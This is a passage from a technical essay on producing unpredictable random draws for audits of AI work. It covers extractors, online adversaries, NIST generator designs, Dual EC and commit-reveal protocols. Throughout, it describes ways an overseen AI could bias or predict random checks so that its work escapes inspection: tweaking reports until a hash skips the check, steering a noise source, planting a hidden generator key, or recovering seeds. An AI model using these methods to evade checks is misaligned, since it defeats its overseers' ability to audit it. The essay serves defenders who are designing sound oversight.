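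But the source must never adapt to the seed, because the extractor is a fixed function to an adversary who knows the seed. In the four-bit example, an adversary who knows the seed and can make the second and third raw bits equal can force the second output bit to be 0 every time. The source loses only one of its four bits of min-entropy, and a statistical test that checks each raw bit separately would not detect the change.

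A seed taken from the same device as the raw bits may not be independent of them, since a shared fault can affect both. Reusing a seed can also make later raw bits depend on it. If an AI sees the raw bits and outputs of past blocks, it can work out the seed and then use any influence it has over later blocks. The leftover hash lemma alone doesn't cover sources that may depend on earlier uses of the extractor with the same seed. *Extracting Randomness from Extractor-Dependent Sources* (Dodis, Vaikuntanathan and Wichs, 2020) studies such sources.

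### An adversary who can change the surroundings

An AI that can adjust the temperature or supply voltage of a noise circuit has some control over the source, even if it can't choose the bits. Barak, Shaltiel and Tromer designed an extractor for this case. In their model, the adversary can put the source into any of 2^t conditions. It may also choose the source's output distribution in each condition, as long as at least k bits of min-entropy remain. The manufacturer then picks a seed at random and publishes it, and the adversary chooses a condition after seeing the seed.

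They proved that hashing with a suitable family, such as Toeplitz hashing, can withstand

t = (k − m)/2 − 2 log₂(1/ε) − 1,

where m is the number of output bits. With k = 512, m = 256 and ε = 2^−35, t is 128 − 70 − 1 = 57. The seed then works for all 2^57 conditions at once, except with a probability of 2^−35.

The proof limits the number of bad seeds. In this example, for each condition, at most one seed in 2^92 fails. With 2^57 conditions, at most one seed in 2^35 fails for at least one of them. Each doubling of the number of conditions requires two more bits of min-entropy. For a source that nobody can influence, the same 512 bits would give 256 output bits with an error of only 2^−128.

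A larger family of functions can withstand more conditions. With a seed 16 times as long as the raw block, t rises to 667 even if the source has only 448 bits of min-entropy, but the extractor runs more slowly. Skorski (2014), in a paper with the same main title, later improved the analysis so that a given level of security requires less min-entropy and running time.

Even 57 is more than enough for slow physical controls. An AI with ten 32-position dials could create only 2^50 conditions. But the dial settings must not depend on the raw bits of the current block. An AI that reads each raw bit and adjusts the voltage before the next one has far more options, because it can plan a different response to every possible string of earlier bits. It also knows the seed, so the extractor is a fixed function and Santha and Vazirani's result applies. Operators can prevent this by hiding the raw bits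 from the AI until the block is complete.

The manufacturer also has to make sure that k bits of min-entropy remain under every condition the AI can create. No extractor could have restored the entropy lost by the microcontroller that Markettos and Moore disturbed, whose 64-bit output had less than 12 bits of entropy left.

Tests of the extracted bits would not reveal such a loss. Barak, Shaltiel and Tromer fed their extractor 90 megabytes of English text, including *Moby Dick*, *Frankenstein* and the works of Shakespeare. The output passed the DIEHARD suite of statistical tests, after a first attempt in which one test found anomalies that they traced to nearly identical copies of some of the books. But anyone with the same texts and the public seed could have calculated all the output.

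### Two sources instead of a seed

Two independent sources can produce nearly uniform bits without a seed, even if neither is uniform. One simple *two-source extractor* takes two strings of equal length, counts the positions where both have a 1, and outputs whether the count is odd or even. If each string is 1,000 bits long and has 600 bits of min-entropy, the output is within 2^−101 of a fair bit. This is consistent with the impossibility results because whoever shapes one string doesn't know the other, so the other acts much like a seed.

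The guarantee fails if the sources are not independent. If the second string were a copy of the first, the count would be the number of ones in the first. A source with 999 bits of min-entropy could always have an even number of ones, and the output would always be 0.

Two noise circuits on one power supply may not be independent, because interference on the supply can affect both. Using different instruments in different places makes a shared disturbance less likely, but *How to Extract Useful Randomness from Unreliable Sources* (Aggarwal, Obremski and colleagues, 2020) points out that every instrument and every operator must then be trustworthy. *Leakage-Resilient Extractors against Number-on-Forehead Protocols* (2025) also questions whether the usual assumptions are realistic, since a natural source may at unknown times produce samples with no randomness at all. It discusses a model with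 weaker assumptions, in which some sources are bad and each bad source may depend on at most a few of the good ones. Extraction is still possible in that model, but an AI that watches a draw as it happens may see far more than a few of the inputs.

### Blocks that react to earlier blocks

The *online non-oblivious symbol-fixing source* is a closer model of an agent acting in real time. It is a sequence of blocks, each a string of bits. The good blocks are random and independent of each other. An adversary chooses the bad blocks, and each can depend in any way on the blocks before it but not on later ones. For example, an AI that controls some of the devices contributing to a draw could read every contribution so far before choosing its own.

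Aggarwal, Obremski and colleagues introduced this model in 2020 under a different name. They proved that for any fixed proportion of good blocks below 100%, such as 99%, no fixed function can extract even one nearly fair bit once there are enough blocks. This remains true if the good blocks are perfectly uniform.

Suppose the output is the majority of 10,000 bits, one from each block, and 1% of the blocks are bad. If all 100 bad bits are ones, they add about 50 to the expected number of ones. The standard deviation from the good bits is also about 50, so the majority is 1 about 84% of the time. With a million blocks, the 10,000 bad ones add about 5,000, while the standard deviation is only about 500, so the adversary almost always gets the result it wants. Parity is even worse, because an adversary who controls just the last block can choose the result.

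Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues (2024), in *Condensing and Extracting Against Online Adversaries*, show that for one-bit blocks, 97% of them good, no function can guarantee an error below 0.01. They measure how much each bit, when it appears, changes the probability that the final output is 1. For a fair output, this probability starts at 50% and ends at 0% or 100%. The bits together produce that whole change, so some of them must have non-negligible influence, and the adversary can control the most influential ones.

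Extraction becomes possible again if bad blocks are rare enough. For a sequence of ℓ one-bit blocks, the same researchers constructed an extractor that tolerates up to ℓ/(C log ℓ) bad ones, where C is a large constant, with an error of 0.01. The result is striking in theory but of little use for a random check, because an error of 0.01 can reduce the probability of a 1% check to zero.

Preventing blocks from influencing each other helps more than adding blocks. *Complete Characterization of Randomness Extraction from DAG-Correlated Sources* (Aggarwal, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how extraction depends on which blocks can influence which others. If at most t blocks are bad and there are t + 1 blocks that can't influence each other, the bitwise parity of those t + 1 blocks is perfectly uniform, because at least one of them is good and the others can't depend on it.

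If the producer of each block can see all the earlier ones, a single bad block rules out a negligible error. Splitting the blocks into groups helps. For example, two teams could each produce three blocks in order, with neither able to see the other's work. Perfect extraction is then possible with one bad block among the six. Nearly perfect extraction is possible with three bad blocks, and the error shrinks rapidly as the blocks get longer. This depends entirely on the separation between the teams, so an AI that could read both teams' blocks would defeat it.

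### Condensing when extraction is impossible

A condenser is designed to produce output with nearly full min-entropy instead of uniform output. Chattopadhyay, Gurumukhani and Ringach (2023) found in *On the Existence of Seedless Condensers* that this is possible against an online adversary whenever more than half of the blocks are good. Apart from a small error ε, the gap between m and the min-entropy of an m-bit output then grows only logarithmically in m/ε. When exactly half of the blocks are good, no function can raise the min-entropy much above m/2.

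The case of two blocks, one of them bad, shows why this limit holds. Each value of the first block leaves a set of outputs that are still possible. If some value leaves at most 2^(m/2) outputs, an adversary who controls the first block can choose that value, and the output then has at most m/2 bits of min-entropy. If every value leaves more than that, a randomly chosen set of a few times 2^(m/2) outputs will include at least one possible output for nearly every value. An adversary who controls the second block can see the first and steer the output into this small set.

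The 2023 result proved that good condensers exist without giving a practical way to build one. The 2024 paper gave the first explicit constructions that work with 51% good blocks. The simplest one splits the sequence in half and uses the first half as the source and the second as the seed. Each half must contain some good blocks because more than half of all the blocks are good. With only 50%, they might all be in the same half. The bad blocks in the second half can depend on the first half, so the seed isn't fully independent of the source, and the output is condensed but not uniform.

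These results assume that bad blocks can depend only on earlier good ones. If they could also depend on later good ones, no condenser could raise the rate above the proportion of good blocks, so 60% good blocks could give a rate of at most 0.6. An operator who accepts a late contribution after seeing the others can therefore undo the guarantee.

Condensed output is useful when the event to prevent is already very unlikely. Suppose an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers, and a checker must test the answer without repeating the work. A standard test multiplies both the original tables and the claimed product by a random list of zeros and ones, then compares the results. With uniform bits, a wrong product passes one test with probability at most 1/2, and 40 tests with probability at most 2^−40. If the bits come from a condenser whose output is 10 bits short of full min-entropy, the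 second bound rises to 2^−30 plus the condenser's error. A designer can allow for this by running more tests.

The condenser may contribute the larger part of the error. The 2024 construction for short blocks needs a block length that grows as a power of 1/ε, so a very small error ε would require extremely long blocks.

A condenser is not enough for a check lottery, because the bad outcome, no check, is already likely. In the example with a 6% check rate and a 5% threshold, the scheme could tolerate a shortfall of only about 0.015 bits, while a condenser may leave a shortfall of several bits. A condenser works better for a scheme that checks nearly everything. If the scheme is designed to skip 1% of items at random and the condenser's output is three bits short, it skips at most 8%, plus the condenser's error.

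Aggarwal, Obremski and colleagues offer another partial substitute for uniform bits. Their *somewhere-extractor* produces several strings, at least one of which is nearly uniform, although nobody knows which. Given three blocks, two of them good, it applies one two-source extractor to the first and second blocks, and another to the third block and the first two combined. If the third block is good, the second extractor works because it has two independent sources. Otherwise the first two blocks are both good, so the first extractor works. Such strings suit tasks like a randomised search for a solution that is easy to verify, because a program can run the search once with each string and keep any answer that proves correct.

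### Which tasks survive imperfect randomness

Programs that use randomness to speed up a calculation can work with surprisingly poor sources. The program takes one sample from the source, puts it through a seeded extractor with every possible seed, runs the calculation on each result and takes the majority answer. This requires no random seed, and extractors with very short seeds make it practical. The method works because the calculation has a right answer, which most of the runs will find. It doesn't work for a lottery, which has no right answer to find. A majority vote over all the seeds would be just another fixed function of the raw bits, and an adversary with a Santha-Vazirani source could bias it.

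Dodis, Ong and colleagues (2004), in *On the (Im)possibility of Cryptography with Imperfect Randomness*, proved that several basic cryptographic tasks are impossible if the only available sources of randomness have slightly less than perfect entropy. They include encryption, secret sharing (splitting a secret into pieces that are useless separately) and *bit commitment*, the digital equivalent of putting a choice in a sealed envelope. The result also covers zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and joint calculations between two parties who want to keep their inputs private.

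An encryption scheme must encrypt "yes" and "no" differently for most values of the random bits, or the receiver couldn't tell them apart. Dodis, Ong and colleagues showed that whenever two efficient functions differ on a noticeable share of their inputs, there is a slightly biased Santha-Vazirani source that makes their outputs distinguishable. An eavesdropper who knows the bias can then learn something about the message. Improving the scheme doesn't help, because the source can be chosen after the scheme is fixed.

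Austrin and colleagues extended these results to adversaries with limited computing power. They imagine a virus on an honest party's computer that can see the party's internal state and tamper with some of its random bits, but can't send messages out. If it can tamper with each bit with probability p, an outside partner can break encryption, commitments or zero-knowledge proofs with an advantage at least proportional to p. For public-key encryption, the virus doesn't need to know the message. An AI that can influence the random number generator on an operator's machine, but has no other way to communicate, would be in much the same position.

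Digital signatures are more robust, since a small loss of min-entropy barely helps a forger. Austrin and colleagues showed how to protect signatures and identification protocols against tampering, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and provided p is small enough and shrinks as the keys get longer. An operator with slightly flawed randomness may therefore still be able to sign the record of a draw safely. Sealing a contribution to a joint draw is riskier, because a flawed commitment could reveal something about the contribution to participants who have not yet chosen theirs.

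## Stretching a short seed into many draws

A team can roll dice for a 256-bit seed once a day, but not for every item that a busy AI system produces. Most software therefore gets its random numbers from a deterministic generator, which stretches one seed into as many draws as anyone needs. The AI can't predict those draws as long as the seed stays secret and the mathematical problem behind the generator stays too hard for the AI to solve.

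### How a generator works

A generator keeps a secret *state*, which it first calculates from the seed. *Random Number Generation, Revisited* (Dodis, Pointcheval and colleagues, 2013) describes the generator with two functions. *Next* runs when a program requests random numbers and turns the current state into an output and a new state. *Refresh* runs in the background and mixes fresh input, such as raw bits from a noise circuit, into the state. Reseeding means refreshing with enough entropy to make the whole state unpredictable again.

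Suppose a toy generator has a state between 0 and 15. *Next* multiplies the state by 5, adds 3, keeps the remainder after division by 16, and outputs the result. From a seed of 7 it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on, producing each of the 16 numbers once before it repeats. But even and odd numbers alternate, so a scheme that checks an item whenever the number is even would check every other item. Anyone who learns the state can also find the previous one by subtracting 3, multiplying by 13 and taking the remainder after division by 16.

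A cryptographic generator avoids both problems by using a hash function or a cipher. One simple design hashes the state with the word "output" attached to produce each output, then hashes the same state with the word "state" attached to produce the next state. Someone who steals the new state can't work out the old one without reversing the hash, so past outputs stay hidden. For example, an operator might draw items on Monday for people to review on Friday. If the AI reads the generator's state on Wednesday, it can't use that state to work out Monday's draw, although it could still read the items from a saved copy of the list.

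A stolen state reveals every later output until the generator reseeds, and reseeding restores secrecy only if it adds enough fresh entropy at once. Suppose the AI knows the state and sees every output, and the generator mixes in one unpredictable bit before each output. The AI calculates the output for a 0 and for a 1, sees which is right, and knows the new state. After 128 outputs it has tried only 256 possibilities. If the generator had saved up those 128 bits and added them together, the AI would have had to search through 2^128 possibilities.

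### NIST's four constructions

*Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, NIST SP 800-90C, September 2025) sets out four ways to combine entropy sources with deterministic generators. The constructions differ mainly in where the generator gets its entropy and how often.

| Construction | Where its randomness comes from | Are future outputs safe again after a leak? | Full-entropy output? |
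|---|---|---|---|
| RBG1 | Another generator, once, over a physically secure channel | No | No |
| RBG2(P) | Its own physical source | Yes, if it reseeds | No |
| RBG2(NP) | Its own non-physical source, such as system timings | Yes, if it reseeds | No |
| RBG3 | Its own physical source, for every output | Yes | Yes |
| RBGC, top of the tree | An RBG2, an RBG3 or a full-entropy source | Yes, if it reseeds | No |
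| RBGC, lower in the tree | A parent generator on the same computing platform | No guarantee | No |

*Full entropy* here means at least 1 − 2^−32 bits of entropy per output bit. *Prediction resistance* is the standard's term for making future outputs safe again.

If an AI runs on the same machine as the generator, RBG3 gives the best protection, because stealing the generator's state doesn't reveal the next output. One version, RBG3(XOR), flips a bit of the deterministic generator's output wherever the matching bit from the physical source is 1. These fresh bits hide the result even if the AI knows the generator's state, and if the physical source fails unnoticed, the AI still has to predict the deterministic generator. The other version, RBG3(RS), reseeds continuously.

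An RBG2(P) comes close if the operator makes it reseed just before each draw, but the standard leaves reseeding optional. An RBG2(NP) is less suitable because the AI can cause or time some of the events the generator relies on. Barker and colleagues also assume that physical sources are generally more reliable than non-physical ones. The lower generators in an RBGC tree are the worst choice, because an AI that knows a parent's state when the parent seeds a child can calculate the child's outputs too.

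RBG1 can still be a good choice for a sealed device that the AI can't reach, because the generator only needs to recover if its state leaks. But it is seeded only once, so that seed has to be good. For 256-bit security, SP 800-90C calls for 384 random bits instead of 256. With dice, that extra margin means 149 rolls instead of 100.

No construction can protect an output after it leaves the generator. If the AI can read the memory of the program that receives the draw, it learns the result however good the generator is. Moving both the generator and that program to another machine therefore helps more than choosing a better construction.

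### The Linux generator

Most servers run Linux, and their programs usually get random numbers from its built-in generator. *Security Analysis of Pseudo-Random Number Generators with Input* (Dodis, Pointcheval and colleagues, 2013) compared that generator with a strict requirement called *robustness*. Under this requirement, an adversary may influence the generator's inputs and sometimes read or replace its state. The outputs must still look random whenever enough fresh entropy has arrived since the last compromise, even if each input added only a little.

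The Linux generator failed for two reasons. First, it estimated the entropy of events from their timing, and passed fresh input to the part that produced outputs only when the estimate was high enough. Dodis and colleagues described unpredictable inputs that the estimator rated at zero, so a compromised generator would keep collecting entropy without ever using it. They also described predictable inputs that the estimator rated highly. Second, the generator mixed inputs into its state with a fixed linear function, so an adversary who knew the function could choose inputs that had plenty of entropy but largely cancelled out in the state.

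They proposed a replacement that uses an extractor. The generator has a public random value X, and each refresh turns the state S and an input I into

S × X + I,

where the multiplication and addition are special versions for strings of bits. After three inputs the state is S × X³ + I₁ × X² + I₂ × X + I₃. This is a form of universal hashing, so the state keeps the entropy of the inputs even if it arrives slowly. *Next* then extracts a nearly uniform key from the state, and a standard generator stretches the key. X works as an extractor seed, with the usual condition that the inputs must not depend on it.

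Dodis and colleagues did not show that anyone could exploit the Linux weaknesses in practice. Harris (2013) wrote in */dev/random is not robust*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that "it is not at all clear that their analysis actually matters". That doubt was reasonable for an ordinary server in 2013, because an attacker had to both learn the generator's state and shape its inputs. An AI whose own activity feeds the generator all day is much closer to the adversary that Dodis and colleagues describe.

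Linux developers later replaced the parts that the paper had criticised. In 2016 they switched the output stage to the cipher ChaCha20. In 2022 they replaced the linear mixing with a cryptographic hash, BLAKE2s, and made the generator overwrite its key after each use. Linux now uses the entropy estimate only to determine when the generator is first ready after start-up, and reseeding then follows a timer, normally about once a minute. The new mixing is much harder to cancel out, but it relies on a fixed hash, which can't extract randomness well from every possible source. Developers accept this limitation because nobody knows how to exploit it with realistic inputs.

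### Where the guarantee becomes computational

Once a generator's output is longer than its seed, the guarantee is only computational: a limit on what a realistic adversary can do.

Barker and colleagues state this limit as a guessing game. An adversary gets a sequence of bits and has to say whether it came from the generator or from a perfect source. If the generator has a security strength of s bits and the adversary can do 2^w computations, with w no larger than s, the chance of a right answer should be at most

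1/2 + 2^(w−s−1) + ε,

where ε is at most 2^−32 and the generator produces no more than 2^64 bits. With s = 256 and w = 100, far more computation than anyone has available, the middle term is 2^−157.

The same limit applies to a random check. If the generator made some event noticeably more or less likely, an adversary could use that event to win the game. The probability of any event the adversary can recognise can therefore change by at most twice the excess over 1/2, or about one in two billion here. A 6% check rate would effectively stay at 6%. The limit also covers the generator's whole output, so errors don't add up across draws as they do with separately extracted bits.

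But the formula is an unproven expectation. The estimate of s for a cipher like AES is based on the best attacks cryptographers have found in decades of trying, and a better attack would lower it.

### A generator with a hidden key

From 2006 to 2014, NIST's standard for deterministic generators included Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. It relied on an *elliptic curve*, a set of points that can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but for a well-chosen curve, working out the number from the original point and the result should be infeasible.

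Dual EC used two fixed points, one to calculate its outputs and the other to update its state. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points could have made one a secret multiple of the other. Anyone who knew that multiplier could use about 32 bytes of output to calculate the generator's next state and all its later output. The output would have looked just as random to everyone else.

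No public evidence proves that the NSA kept such a number, but 2013 news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion, and NIST withdrew Dual EC the following year. In 2015, the network equipment company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewall software. Researchers discovered that in 2012 someone had replaced Juniper's version of one of the Dual EC points, which could have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

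A designer with a hidden key can still compromise a generator that hides its past outputs after a leak. Cryptographers have constructed generators of this kind that let the designer recover the initial state, and with it every output, from a single output.

An AI that writes the code for a draw could be in the same position as Dual EC's designer. It might propose a new generator or change a constant in an old one, and testing the output would not expose the problem. Operators can avoid this by using a standard generator that people designed before the AI existed, and by comparing its code and constants with the published version. NIST's current generators can use AES and the SHA-2 hash functions, which are both more than 20 years old. In September 2025, NIST announced that it was planning to revise its generator standard again.

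### Neural networks that predict weak generators

The toy generator above is a small *linear congruential generator*. Games and simulations have used larger versions for decades. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next numbers in sequences from such generators. The networks had to do this from earlier numbers, without being given the multiplier or the number added at each step. They succeeded for moduli (the numbers that the generators divide by) up to 2^32 if the modulus was the same as in training, and up to 2^16 if it was new.

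Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, moved on to *permuted congruential generators*, which scramble the state before they output it. The popular Python library NumPy uses one by default. Transformers with up to 50 million parameters, trained on up to 5 billion tokens, learned generators with moduli up to 2^22 and predicted them reliably even when each output was cut to a single bit. The single-bit result is the most relevant to random checks, because the decision whether to check is one bit.

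The number of outputs a network needed grew with the square root of the modulus, which is about 2,000 for a modulus of 2^22. NumPy's generator has a modulus of 2^128, so if that trend continued, a network would need about 2^64 outputs, or 18 billion billion. The experiments therefore did not break NumPy's generator, although it was not designed to resist an adversary.

An AI that can run code can attack a weak generator with textbook methods, which often work better than learning from examples. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs from the Mersenne Twister, the generator behind Python's ordinary `random` module, can work out its complete state. An AI that sees only which items people checked gets much less information. At a check rate of 6%, each result carries about 0.33 bits, so the AI would need at least 61,000 results to determine the 19,937-bit state. A busy system could produce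 that many within weeks. Python's documentation warns against using `random` for security and recommends the `secrets` module instead.

No published experiment has shown a neural network predicting a full-strength standard cryptographic generator, such as one based on AES, SHA-2 or ChaCha20. This is weak evidence about what a future AI could find, but the ordinary generators in these experiments follow simple arithmetic patterns that a network can discover. Cryptographers design ciphers and hashes to leave no such patterns, and have spent decades looking for any that remain.

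### Draws that hash the AI's own work

Some systems calculate the draw from the item itself so that they don't have to keep a secret. A program might hash each report and select the report for checking if the hash falls in the lowest 6% of its range. This makes the draw easy to verify, but the AI can keep making small edits, such as adding or removing a comma, until the hash falls outside the lowest 6%. Even with a 90% check rate, it would need only ten attempts on average.

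Adding a secret key to the hash stops the AI from calculating the result. The key needs the same protection as a generator seed. The AI must also be unable to submit many versions of the same report and keep one that escapes the check.

Cryptographers face a similar problem when they turn an interactive proof into a written one. In many proof systems, a *prover* makes a claim about a long calculation, and a *verifier* asks a random question about it. A dishonest prover is unlikely to have a good answer because it committed to its claim before hearing the question. In the *Fiat-Shamir method*, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986, the prover hashes its own messages and uses the result in place of the verifier's random question, so anyone can check the proof later without taking part.

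When a hash of the prover's first message determines the random question, a dishonest prover can make as many attempts as its computing power allows. Suppose a false claim has a 2^−20 chance of passing, or about one in a million. A prover facing a live verifier gets only that chance, but one using a hash can privately try about a million versions of its first message and publish one that works. Designers usually deal with this by making each attempt's chance of success far smaller, such as 2^−128.

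In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) found a deeper problem in a well-known proof system of this kind that developers use in practice. The calculation that a prover makes claims about can itself include the hash function, so the prover can design the calculation around the question the hash will produce and give a convincing proof of a false result. The attack works for every choice of hash function. For any program and any desired output, they could also construct a program that behaves identically and an accepted proof that the new program gives that output.

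The result concerns the Fiat-Shamir method applied to a particular type of proof system, not every use of the method, and it does not break hash functions. In the most practical version, the attacker chooses the program after knowing the hash. An AI that writes both a program and the proof that the program ran correctly would have that choice. A human verifier can remove it by choosing a fresh random question after the AI has fixed its program and claim.

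### What the mathematics of late 2026 changes

AI systems made several discoveries in 2026 that affect the theory behind cryptography. The most general is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI released in October. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of short conditions. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Lance Fortnow (2026) reports that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days.

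The search for a generator's seed can be written as a 3-SAT problem, so the result rules out one kind of theoretical guarantee. If a generator's work grows only in proportion to its seed length, the time needed to find the seed can't be fully exponential in that length.

The new bound does not imply that anyone can find a 256-bit seed faster, because it depends on the number of variables in the puzzle, and describing a cipher takes thousands of variables for its intermediate steps. If, for illustration, a puzzle with n variables took 2^(n / log₂ n) steps and the cipher needed 10,000 variables, the search would take about 2^753 steps, while trying every seed takes only 2^256. A practical method for solving all such puzzles quickly would break every deterministic generator, but no one knows whether such a method exists even in theory, which is the P versus NP question.

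The lattice results that Anthropic published in November have less to do with ordinary generators. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Hard problems about them are the basis of two NIST standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM, which lets two machines agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on a family of structured lattices. Against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

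The attack matters in theory because the computation it needs grows slowly as one dimension of the lattice, the degree, increases. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards fix the degree at 256, 512 or 1,024, much too small for the attack to help. The review group expects improvements and recommends the highest security level that each application can support. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and run on ordinary computers, but are only slightly faster than exponential. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster.

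A third set of discoveries is still mostly secret. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They didn't name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency had already confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

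The best public clue is in the NSA's guidance, which lists algorithms for operators to find in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the list includes the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. He infers that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred RSA and a larger curve. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance doesn't call the listed algorithms broken. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one of these curves, P-256, was broken in the sense cryptographers use.

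Valsorda is more likely to be right, though the evidence is indirect and may stay that way for some time. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants to see later findings first. Anyone designing a draw should therefore treat 256-bit curves as unsafe and RSA as temporary.

This affects any generator that relies on curves. Dual EC could run on P-256, and anyone who could solve the hard problem on that curve could calculate the secret multiplier without having chosen the points. The same risk applies to some public randomness beacons. The Blum Blum Shub generator has a proof that predicting its output is as hard as factoring, but it would fail if someone found a fast way to factor.

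Generators that use ciphers and hashes don't depend on curves, factoring or lattices, and none of these sources reports a weakness in the full-strength standard ones. The NSA's list is poor evidence of their safety, because it concerns key exchange, signatures and certificates. The continued support for ML-KEM and ML-DSA is better evidence, because both use the SHA-3 hash functions internally and a serious weakness in SHA-3 would undermine them too.

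AI has made some progress against AES. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, an account of results from July 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a version of AES-128 shortened from 10 rounds to 7. Even against this shortened version, according to the same account, the attack needs 2^105 inputs of the attacker's choice, which is about 280 trillion times as much data as SP 800-90C lets a generator produce. A large quantum computer could in principle reduce the search for a 256-bit seed to about 2^128 steps, which is still out of reach.

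For most draws, the new discoveries therefore matter less for the generator than for how its seed is delivered. An operator who sends a seed to another machine over an encrypted connection may be relying on a 256-bit curve to agree on the encryption key. An AI that recorded the connection and later broke the curve could recover the seed and calculate every draw the generator had yet to make. Steven Bellovin notes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA has to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas a draw's seed usually has to stay secret only until the AI finishes the work that the draw governs. Operators can shorten that time by reseeding often, and can avoid sending the seed over a network by generating it on the machine that makes the draw.

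## Combining contributions so that no one party decides

A generator's draws are only as trustworthy as the source of its seed. If no single person or device is trustworthy enough, several can each contribute random bits, and an operator can calculate the seed, or the draw itself, from all the bits.

### One secret contribution is enough

The simplest way to combine strings of bits is *XOR*, which gives a 1 in every position where an odd number of the strings have a 1. Combining 1010 with 0111 gives 1101. If one contribution is perfectly random and the others don't depend on it, every result is equally likely, because for any given values of the others, each possible value of the random one produces a different result. One honest party out of a hundred is therefore enough to make the result random, even if the other 99 work together and have unlimited computing power.

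If the contributions are independent, the result is at least as close to uniform as the best of them, even when none is perfectly uniform. Combining two flips of the 60% coin from the earlier example cuts the distance from 0.1 to 0.02, and a third flip cuts it to 0.004.

Combining contributions by XOR fails if one party is a *last mover*, which sees the other contributions before choosing its own. If the others combine to 1101 and the last mover wants 0000, it contributes 1101. The honest party's bits are still perfectly random, but they have no effect on the result. A last mover is the simplest case of the online adversary that defeats extractors.

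### A source that can watch the others

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein argued on the cr.yp.to blog (2014) that adding a source of randomness can do harm if the new source can observe the others. Operating systems usually hash several sources together on the assumption that an extra one can't. A malicious device could privately test contributions until the hash began with four bits of its choice, which would take 16 attempts on average. Each further bit doubles the work, so the device can't control the whole output as it could with XOR. But some digital signature schemes reveal the signer's secret key if an attacker can predict just the first four bits of the random number behind each signature.

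A random check is much easier to evade. At a 6% check rate, 94% of outputs leave a given item unchecked, so the device would need only 1.06 attempts on average to avoid a check.

Bernstein suggests reading the least suspicious source last and making the hash slow to compute. He would also stop adding entropy once a machine has one good 256-bit seed, since every addition gives a malicious source another opportunity. This conflicts with the usual advice to reseed often, but he argues that an attacker who has seen the generator's state could already have the machine's long-term keys, so making later numbers unpredictable gains little. That argument is reasonable for a web server but weak for an oversight scheme, which needs tomorrow's draws to be secret even if the state leaked today. Such a scheme should keep reseeding from a source that the AI can't observe or influence.

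John Kelsey, who helped write NIST's randomness standards, doubted that the attack was realistic. Kelsey (2014) points out in *Entropy Attacks!* that it needs code that controls one source, reads all the others and repeats the system's own calculations, and that such code could simply leak the keys or seeds. He is mostly right in the case of a draw, because an AI that can read every input already knows the outcome. The exception is a component that cannot send messages to the AI. For example, if an AI wrote the firmware of a noise device that shares a circuit board with two others, the device might be unable to send its observations to the AI but could still make "no check" more likely.

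Isolating the sources from each other prevents this. When the contributors are people or organisations that have to exchange messages, Kelsey's solution is for each to commit to a number and reveal it only after seeing everyone else's commitment.

### Commit and reveal

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) introduced this method with the story of a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and have to decide who gets the car. If Alice flips a coin, Bob has to take her word for the result.

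In the simplest version, Alice and Bob agree on a function f that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Alice picks a secret number x and sends Bob f(x). Bob guesses whether x is odd or even. Alice then sends x, and Bob checks that f(x) matches the value she sent earlier. If Bob guessed right, he gets the car. Alice can't change x after hearing the guess, and Bob can't work out x before guessing.

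A function can be hard to reverse and still give away whether x is odd or even, so Blum based the full protocol on the difficulty of factoring:

1. Bob multiplies two secret primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product n.
2. Alice picks a random x that has no factor in common with n, and sends Bob the remainder when x² is divided by n.
3. Several numbers below n give that same remainder. A quick calculation called the *Jacobi symbol*, which doesn't require knowing the primes, gives +1 for half of them and −1 for the other half. Bob guesses the symbol of Alice's number.
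4. Alice reveals x, and Bob checks it.

With n = 7 × 11 = 77 and x = 10, Alice sends 23. The numbers 10, 32, 45 and 67 all give 23. Bob knows the primes, so he can list all four, but he can't determine which one Alice picked, even with unlimited computing power. The symbol is +1 for 10 and 67, and −1 for 32 and 45. If Bob correctly guesses +1, Alice can cheat only by finding 32 or 45 and claiming she picked it. But the difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so finding 45 would let her factor n.

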